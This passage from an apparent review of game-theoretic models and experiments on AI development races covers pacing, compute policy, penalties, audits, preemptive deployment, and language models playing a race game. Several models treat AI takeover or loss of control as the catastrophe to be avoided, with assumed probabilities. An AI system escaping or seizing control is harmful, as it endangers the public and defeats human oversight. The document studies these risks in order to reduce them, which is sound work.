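Stafford and colleagues also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a dead heat is the most dangerous position when everyone's capability is public. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most dangerous position can be that of a state that is behind, desperate to win and just capable enough to have a chance. Such a state uses a technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance with less risk, so it would have reason to be more careful. A state too far behind to win does not try. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore make a bitter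 rivalry safer and a milder one more dangerous. In all three models, more enmity never makes a race safer.

### How many rivals, and how much they can spend

Some people conclude from the basic model that fewer AI companies would be safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports this with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, which raises the chance that AGI brings disaster when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. A firm that quits would still suffer from a disaster caused by the others, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

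*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same authors, found the opposite. In its model, disaster strikes if any player goes past an unknown limit, so the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone. The risk is highest with two players, provided that nobody values winning more than avoiding the disaster. In one example, where winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the disaster, the chance of disaster is 6.7 percent with two players and 4.5 percent with five. If a small advantage is ten times as decisive, those chances rise to 42 and 32 percent.

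The reason is that a disaster is equally bad for a player no matter how many others it affects, while a little extra risk improves a player's chance of winning less when there are more rivals. The benefit of extra risk is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players, and this falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. These figures describe the safest equilibrium, but there is always another in which everyone is completely reckless, as in the earlier game with an even chance of disaster.

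Polborn assumes that caution uses no resources, while firms in the later model must divide a limited supply of them. The later assumption seems closer to AI companies, whose researchers and computers can work on only one thing at a time. Still, two reasonable models give opposite answers, so theory alone cannot show that merging laboratories would make the race safer. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) describe how competition can make firms release AI too early when there is an advantage in being first, but can also make them hold back so that their rivals run the risky experiments.

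Governments could also change how much computing power developers can afford. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between improving performance and improving safety. The exponent *β* measures how well performance grows with computing power, *α* does the same for safety, and *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If a developer multiplies the computing power for both uses by *k*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of *k*^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, doubling computing power lowers those odds by 16 percent if *θ* is 1.5 and raises them by 19 percent if *θ* is 0.5.

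Making computing power more expensive for everyone therefore improves safety only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, which is when performance increases faster than safety as developers grow. Otherwise a tax on computing power would make disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does, so it is hard to say which case applies.

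A small subsidy for a single developer may also reduce safety, but a large enough one makes disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. A subsidy of that size would amount to picking the winner, and the model leaves out both its cost and the danger of giving one company so much power. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often does harm.

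Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors similarly find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when few firms compete. This goes against the common assumption that limiting computing power must make a race safer.

### When penalties help and when they only slow work

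The models so far assume that every developer works out its best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that developers are more likely to imitate those who earn more, so successful strategies spread. It simulates a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and race over many rounds. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Ignoring the rules saves money and makes a player faster, but it may lead to a setback that wipes out all the player's gains.

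Suppose unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the final prize is worth much more than anything they earn along the way. Two rivals who are both safe share the prize. If both are unsafe, they still share it but reach it sooner, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round unless a setback ruins them. Both do better by being safe if the chance of a setback is more than 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent.

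Safety spreads by itself only when the risk of a setback is much higher, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. A safe player who meets one rival of each kind wins half a prize in total. An unsafe player who meets the same two rivals and avoids a setback wins one and a half prizes, 1.5 times as fast. The safe strategy therefore does better only if the chance of a setback is more than 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78 percent.

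Penalties are useful between 33 and 78 percent, where everyone would gain from safety but recklessness spreads as players imitate one another. Above 78 percent, players become careful without being forced. Below 33 percent, penalties only slow down work that leaves the average player better off. The range in which penalties help widens with more than two competitors, because a larger group is more likely to include someone reckless.

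The results change if the final prize is far off and players depend mainly on what they earn each round. Careful behaviour then spreads by itself, sometimes even where more risk would bring larger gains, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in some of those cases. Jensen and colleagues describe a later study by Han's group that compared taxes on unsafe development with rewards for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but only taxes could hold back innovation too much.

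This is a fair warning against rules for harmless products but a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a setback in the main model takes away only the unsafe player's own gains. The results hold when the racers share the loss, but the model still measures welfare by what the racers earn and leaves out harm to the public. If a disaster could kill people who never joined the race, nobody should accept a 30 percent chance of it in return for faster development. Imitation also describes an industry with many firms better than it describes the few companies at the frontier.

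### What a single choice leaves out

In the example with two teams, the leader took 60 percent of the maximum risk because it could not trust its rival. Both teams would have done better if the leader had been completely safe and the other team had let it win. The leader would have received 1 instead of 0.4, and the other team 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the other team could then have won by lowering its safety level to just below 0.8, and the leader would have had no chance to respond.

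Real developers and governments can change their level of safety many times. A company can slow down for a month, watch what its rivals do and speed up again if they don't follow. Each might then stay careful for fear that the others would otherwise stop being careful. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way. Han and colleagues model a simple version of this behaviour with players who copy their rival's previous move. These players make no difference to the overall result when the prize is close. When it is far off and outsiders seldom catch unsafe behaviour, they do better against reckless rivals than players who are always safe. The ability to respond to rivals may therefore matter least near the end of a race.

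In a race with a single choice, developers can use information only to learn how close their competitors are. In a continuing race, such as the one Fudenberg and Koh describe, they can also use it to check whether competitors are keeping a promise, and respond if they are not. The result that ignorance is safest is therefore weak evidence against embedded evaluators.

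## Models in which rivals choose their speed over time

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that react to each other. Each firm sees how capable the other's AI is and can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which may grow as the firm gets further past it. A firm that paces moves along the threshold at speed *g*, so it keeps making progress.

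At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profit at rate *a*, and its rival's development lowers that profit at rate *b*. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when both advance. Development costs nothing, and a disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

### When pacing pays and when it lasts

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. Their profits grow at a rate of *a* − *b* if both race and only *g*(*a* − *b*) if both pace, but pacing carries no danger. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard it avoids, *h*, is at least as large as the growth it gives up, (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). If the hazard grows as the firms move further past the threshold, *h* stands for the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

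In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *a* is 2, *b* is 1, *g* is one half and the discount rate is 3. If one unit of time is ten years, a firm's own development raises its profit by 20 percent a year, its rival's development lowers that profit by 10 percent a year, and the firm discounts future profits by 30 percent a year. Pacing pays when the hazard is at least 0.5 × 10 percent, or 5 percent, a year. With discount rate *r* and hazard *h*, profits that grow at rate *k* are worth 1/(*r* + *h* − *k*) years of current profit. Joint pacing is therefore worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profit.

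| Effective hazard | Both race (years of profit) | Both pace (years of profit) | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 4.17 | 4 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 9% a year | 3.45 | 4 | Both racing and pacing |
| 12% a year | 3.13 | 4 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

At a hazard of 4 percent, both firms prefer to race. A firm that races from a level start can never fall behind, so it earns at least 4.17 years of profit whatever its rival does. Joint pacing is worth only 4 years of profit, so neither firm would keep a promise to pace. Low risk therefore keeps firms racing even when they trust each other completely. If they also discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only possible outcome.

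In this example, pacing becomes both worthwhile and an equilibrium at a hazard of 5 percent. Racing remains an equilibrium up to (1 − *g*)*a*, which is 10 percent. When both firms slow down, each loses 10 points of growth from its own development but gets 5 back because its rival is slower too. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses all 10. Between 5 and 10 percent, then, each firm does best to match the other. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that at 9 percent, a firm with a small lead earns 3.45 years of profit if it races throughout, but 3.40 if it slows down until its rival catches up and then races again.

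Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent, because pacing gives up less growth. Making AI beyond the threshold less dangerous can have the opposite effect. With *g* at 0.5, if the hazard there fell from 6 to 4 percent, two firms that had been pacing at no risk would start to race and face a 4 percent hazard every year. Stafford and colleagues found a similar problem with safety improvements in their model of states.

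Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the firm behind races until it draws level. The leader will not wait if it is too far above the threshold. It may be too late even for two level firms to benefit from pausing, because their existing systems stay dangerous while they pause. In the example with a 9 percent hazard, if that hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, both firms do better to pause than to race only if safety work can catch up within about 15 months.

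### Progress that rivals cannot see

Two firms can sustain pacing when each threatens to race forever if the other breaks the arrangement. The threat is weaker when progress stays hidden until deployment, because a firm that secretly races for a time *L* gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) and keeps it even if its rival then races too.

How much secrecy pacing can tolerate depends on the hazard. With the same illustrative numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable delay of just over 10 months at a hazard of 6 percent and about six years at 9 percent. Below 5 percent, pacing fails whatever the delay, and from 10 percent upwards it can last whatever the delay. Hidden progress therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, but this would only make pacing possible, not guarantee it, because joint racing is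 an equilibrium whatever the delay. This version of the model assumes that hidden systems are harmless until deployment, which seems wrong for a company that uses an unreleased model to do its own research.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related game in which a firm that stops can never start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster news usually helps, except when each firm suspects that the other would never stop. With quick news, a firm then loses little by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. Still faster news fixes this by making the loss from stopping first small enough to accept. In the paper's numerical example, the exception arises only when each firm puts the chance that its rival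 is willing to stop at roughly 7 to 12 percent, so it is a weak argument against monitoring in general.

### How fast three companies would go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) attaches numbers to a race among three companies, whereas Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate how fast real companies would develop AI. The race covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months in the model. Each company gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between customers and capability research, choosing one split for the whole period.

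In this model, the hazard comes partly from using capable systems and partly from training more capable ones. Each month of safety research removes about 8 percent of all later hazard. Delay therefore makes later systems safer, but it also prolongs exposure to existing systems.

The main inputs are scenario assumptions. Gan takes several from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which supposed, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. In the same example, a government limit on each company's risk would reduce that chance to about 40 percent. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of competition so that this split is an equilibrium.

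The length of the takeoff, *T*, depends on the research share, *x*, as follows:

*e*^(*γT*) = 1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^*ε* × (*e*^(*γT*₀) − 1)

Here *x*₀ is the racing share of 50 percent and *T*₀ is the 18 months the takeoff lasts at that share. The exponent *ε* is 0.5, so four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast. The growth rate *γ* is 0.058 a month, so research capacity at a fixed share doubles every year and *e*^(*γT*) equals 2^(*T*/12). If the companies halve their research share to 25 percent, the right side becomes 1 + √2 × (2^1.5 − 1), or 3.59, and *T* is 22.1 months. The takeoff ends only about four months later because research has diminishing returns and a slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage.

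The table gives Gan's main results. The two approximate durations are calculated from the formula. Under the common rule, all three companies must use the same research share, set at the level that would maximise their joint profits.

| Situation | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but arriving early wins no extra customers | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
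| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but must give 25% of computing power to safety | 75% | about 16 months | 53.6% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research would continue even at a 0.06 percent share of computing power, because total computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share would provide more research computing power than the racing companies had at the start. This result depends on companies continuing to buy chips at the same rate even though they hardly use them for research.

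The last row is more relevant to any delay a government might accept. A year's delay still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, partly because of when the delay occurs. The AI Futures Project notes that limiting research to a constant share of computing power adds most of its delay early, when extra time is least useful. According to Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the takeoff to 1.20 a month at the end, a rate at which a single month would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that slowed companies mainly near the end might therefore reduce risk more for the same total delay.

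### The contest and the hazard externality

To explain the gap between 18 and 69 months, Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard for a company to accept it. Under a common rule, delay only makes the companies wait for their profits, so a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing company counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the figure to 0.75. It also risks losing the market, which adds another 7.5 points. In the model, a company that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins the main commercial prize 55 percent of the time, instead of a third. A racing company therefore requires about 8.3 points of hazard reduction for each month of delay, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

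How much the contest contributes is largely an assumption, because Gan set the strength of competition to produce a research share of 50 percent. The calculation does show that, if the other inputs are right, impatience and the hazard externality could not explain such fast research by themselves.

The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest for customers depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. If arriving early no longer won customers, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If each company first had to count all the danger it creates, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. The order matters because the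 two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize, relative to the danger. If a takeoff at full speed carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's average share would be 44 percent, and the hazard externality would matter more than the contest.

More companies make the race faster in this model. Two companies put 11 percent of their computing power into research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four put in 95 percent, with an 81 percent chance. This result agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although Gan gives each added company its own computers instead of dividing a fixed supply among them.

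### Lone restraint, audits and open publication

If one of the three companies alone cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent of the one a common rule would produce. Most of the drop comes from the careful company no longer adding its own third of the hazard, since the chance would fall to about 61 percent even if its rivals did not slow down at all. One company slowing down alone achieves even less in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the most capable system creates danger.

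Requiring more safety work helps more than this, but companies undo some of the benefit by speeding up. If each must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research but may still race, it puts all the rest into capability research, which shortens the takeoff. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, but it would fall to 4.1 percent if companies also followed a common rule on speed. Gan probably overstates how much companies would speed up, because companies in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff and so lose nothing by abandoning them. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips. The AI Futures Project's proposal would limit the speedup directly by reserving 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety, leaving 5 percent for capability research. By Gan's formula, the takeoff would then last about 33 months.

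Gan applies the same reasoning to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to a limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each company still gains as much from arriving early. Audits could still reduce risk by making safety work more effective. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Racing companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which would bring the chance back up to 66 percent, undoing about a quarter of the reduction.

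Gan's result about audits follows almost directly from the assumption that each company fixes its research share for the whole takeoff. A company therefore cannot respond to anything an auditor reveals about a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond, and the same information may make pacing possible. An accord that kept audit results private would not give companies that information in either model.

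If every company published all its capability findings immediately, the companies would voluntarily choose the same speed as under a common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no contest to win. Each company's research would also advance everyone's AI equally, so a company that slowed down would slow the whole industry and get the full benefit of the reduced danger.

Gan treats this as an ideal case. Companies that publish late keep a head start, and companies that keep some research private again have a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, would also get the findings. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so it ignores deliberate misuse of what companies publish. Actual open-weight releases usually share a finished model and only some of the research behind it, which is far from what Gan's result requires.

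### Where the calibration fails

For some inputs, no strength of competition makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. This happens when:

- a takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months;
- it would carry less than about an 11.8 percent chance of catastrophe;
- the government's limit on risk would leave that chance above about 49 percent, instead of 40;
- more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having capable systems in use, and the rest from training new ones.

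Companies still race in all these cases, and they usually race faster. A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so a company that moves quickly through the most dangerous stages avoids more of it. If Gan keeps the strength of competition at its original value, companies facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95 percent of their computing power into research.

The low-danger case matters because the median AI researcher, in surveys Gan cites, gives a 5 to 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan expects the chance in a full-speed takeoff to be higher than these general estimates. At 10 percent, impatience and the hazard externality would push companies past a 50 percent research share even without a contest for the market, so the claim that the contest drives the race would no longer hold.

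The productivity of safety research matters even more. If researchers learned nothing about safety from extra time, delay would only lengthen exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

### Why rivals may move early despite knowing the danger

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the final decision to deploy AGI. Two players each choose when to deploy. Whoever goes first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

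- for the leader, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, however large it is. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But leading brings an expected gain only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it.

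Suppose the system has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each player 100, and the follower gets no share of the prize. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 20, but the leader expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 120. With a prize of 70, the leader expects to lose 25 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each tries to go first. If a disaster cost 1,000 instead, the players would still deploy for any prize above 20, but they would expect a loss for any prize below 1,020.

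The calculation assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, each would get zero, which is better than losing 25 or 50. Tan's result therefore explains why a player certain that its rival will deploy might deploy a dangerous system itself. It does not show that two players who could see and respond to each other's choices would deploy one.

A player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry. In the same example, suppose a player thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. Deploying first then reduces the expected loss from a disaster by 10, which equals the cost of deployment, so the player would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The more it fears a disaster, the stronger this reason becomes. Tan concludes that a smaller accident would not slow the race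 unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and might speed it up if each side trusted only itself.

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could make developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without a safety certificate. For developers to wait until deployment benefited the two players jointly, the penalty would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller one would still help. Alternatively, the winner could agree to share the prize. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 45 percent. Such an agreement would be difficult to enforce in the situation Tan has in mind, where the winner has a decisive military advantage.

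### Why the models disagree

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain themselves if the danger is great enough, but in Tan's model no amount of danger makes them do so. Firms in both models care only about their own payoffs, but they have different expectations about what their rivals will do. Tan starts with a race already under way and treats the rival's deployment as the default. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. Cooperation in that model can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first.

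The models also make different assumptions about the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and nobody ever wins. In Tan's main case, the loser gets almost nothing. Gan's model is in between, since a late company may still win the market. Today's AI industry looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, because several companies sell models at the same time and watch one another's releases. It would look more like Tan's if a short lead in automated research could become permanent.

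This suggests that rivals could establish restraint more easily early on. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while neither side is close to being able to deploy, but to speed it up near the end, when a player that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first. Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that growing computing power shortens the time a country has to respond if its rival secretly breaks a pause. However, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model prefer to race while the hazard is still low, even with better monitoring.

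## Experiments and simulation games

Experiments with people can test some of the assumptions on which the formal models disagree. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) does this with a game based on an earlier model by Han's group, in which developers imitate those who earn more.

### A race for two pounds

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the expected length was nine rounds.

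The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both played safely and 2 each if both played unsafely. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After each round, each player could see the other's move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

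The table shows what these rules imply for a race of exactly nine rounds. Each figure is one player's expected points.

| This player, its rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe, always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe, always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
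| Always unsafe, always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who never do. When it is 60 or 90 percent, constant racing is bad for both. But a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who makes none, and it adds only about 7 percentage points of risk when the maximum is 60 percent and about 10 when it is 90 percent. For a player deciding whether to take one more risk, the difference between the two maximums is therefore much smaller than 30 points.

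### Two failed predictions

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general taste for risk to predict unsafe choices. To measure that taste, they first had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points.

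Neither prediction held up. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. On average, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

After seeing how people behaved, Fernández Domingos and Han revised their model and added the groups with a maximum risk of 10 percent. These participants chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that also account for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times and came from different places, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The experiment therefore gives only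 weak evidence that people take more risks when the danger is very low.

### Following a rival and falling behind

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and they argue that people also took more risks when they were behind.

The table compares their main regressions with the one they had planned in advance. A positive coefficient means an unsafe move is more likely, and *e* raised to the power of the coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

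| Predictor of an unsafe move | Coefficient in the main regressions | Coefficient in the planned regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 to 0.863 | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 to 0.106 | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |
| Player's own last move was unsafe | −0.193 to 0.022 | −0.620 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Player's first move was unsafe | 0.207 to 0.291 | not included |

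The result about rivals is the stronger of the two. In the main regressions, a player who would otherwise have an even chance of choosing Unsafe would do so 65 to 70 percent of the time after the rival made an unsafe move. In the planned regression, the figure is only 57 percent. That regression accounts for differences in pairs' general level of risk-taking, so part of the apparent copying may just reflect that some pairs were reckless throughout. But those pairs may have been reckless because their members copied each other early on, in which case the planned regression understates the effect.

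The evidence on falling behind is weak, although the paper's title is based on it. The association between being further ahead and making fewer unsafe moves is statistically significant in only one regression (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). Without the player's first move in that regression, *p* rises to 0.113. The significant coefficient also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, the coefficient is 0.466 − 0.296 = 0.17, so players who are further ahead take slightly more risk. The simpler regressions also have a small positive coefficient.

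Results like these are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because researchers who search data after the fact can try many patterns and will find some by luck. Of twenty patterns with no real effect, about one would still pass the usual 5% significance test. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and warn that their coefficients do not show that one move caused the next. Researchers could address both problems in a new experiment by registering these two patterns in advance and having a computer choose the rival's moves at random.

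### Competition itself never changed

Every participant faced one rival and played for the same prize. Nobody played alone against a fixed target, or for a prize that both players could win in full, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Unsafe moves also earned more in each round whatever the rival did, and some people may have chosen them for that reason alone. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but they did not test the effect of reducing it.

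In the earlier contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risks when doing so improved their position relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, or when more of the reward went to the winner. The effect varied with the details of the contest. Most of these experiments did not involve repeated races in which speed adds to a growing danger.

The other large gap is that the risk was private. A reckless winner could lose only its own earnings, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality, which is the harm that one developer's recklessness does to others. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the threat of a shared disaster would make people more careful, because they would have more to lose from provoking a rival, or less careful, because caution would no longer protect them from the other player's choices.

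### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models with the human participants in the game. Both of the original experimenters worked on the paper. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Five of the models were small or inexpensive (OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite). The other two were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

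In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its choices were hard to predict from anything that had happened in the race. For people, the rival's last move was the best single predictor.

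People also differed much more from one another than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. The human participants showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

Some models responded to risk far more strongly than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 72 percent of the time when it was 60 percent, and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Unlike people, Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is close to what would serve both players best given the payoffs above.

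Instructions mattered even more. Pham and colleagues told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, using a six-step scale adapted from the gambles that people had chosen between. The share of unsafe moves was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk made almost no difference to how often they chose unsafe moves.

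A model can also produce a plausible series of moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Its share of unsafe moves also ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story used to present the game, although the rules stayed the same. They did not give this test to the seven other models, so it is weak evidence of how well the Claude models, for instance, understood the game.

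### Races with more than two players

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. Formal models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, and these results don't settle the question, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. Each combination of model, group size and risk level also had only ten races.

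These races also make it difficult to study how falling behind affects players. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a bold executive, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because Unsafe moves are faster, so reckless players tend to end up in front. A leader's recklessness may therefore be the reason it leads, rather than a response to leading. Among human players, winners also chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

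Language models are poor stand-ins for the people who run companies and governments. A researcher who simulated a race with GPT-5-nano would find rivals mostly careful, while one who used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would find them mostly reckless. Adding a sentence about the executive's character to the prompt could reverse either result. Language models are still a cheap way to find flaws in a game before paying people to play it.

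### Tabletop exercises

People with government experience rarely join paid online experiments, but some take part in tabletop exercises, in which players take on roles and respond to a developing scenario. In Intelligence Rising, at least four teams play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, in a race to advanced AI. A facilitator tells the teams the consequences of their decisions.

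TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, bringing two nuclear powers closer to war.

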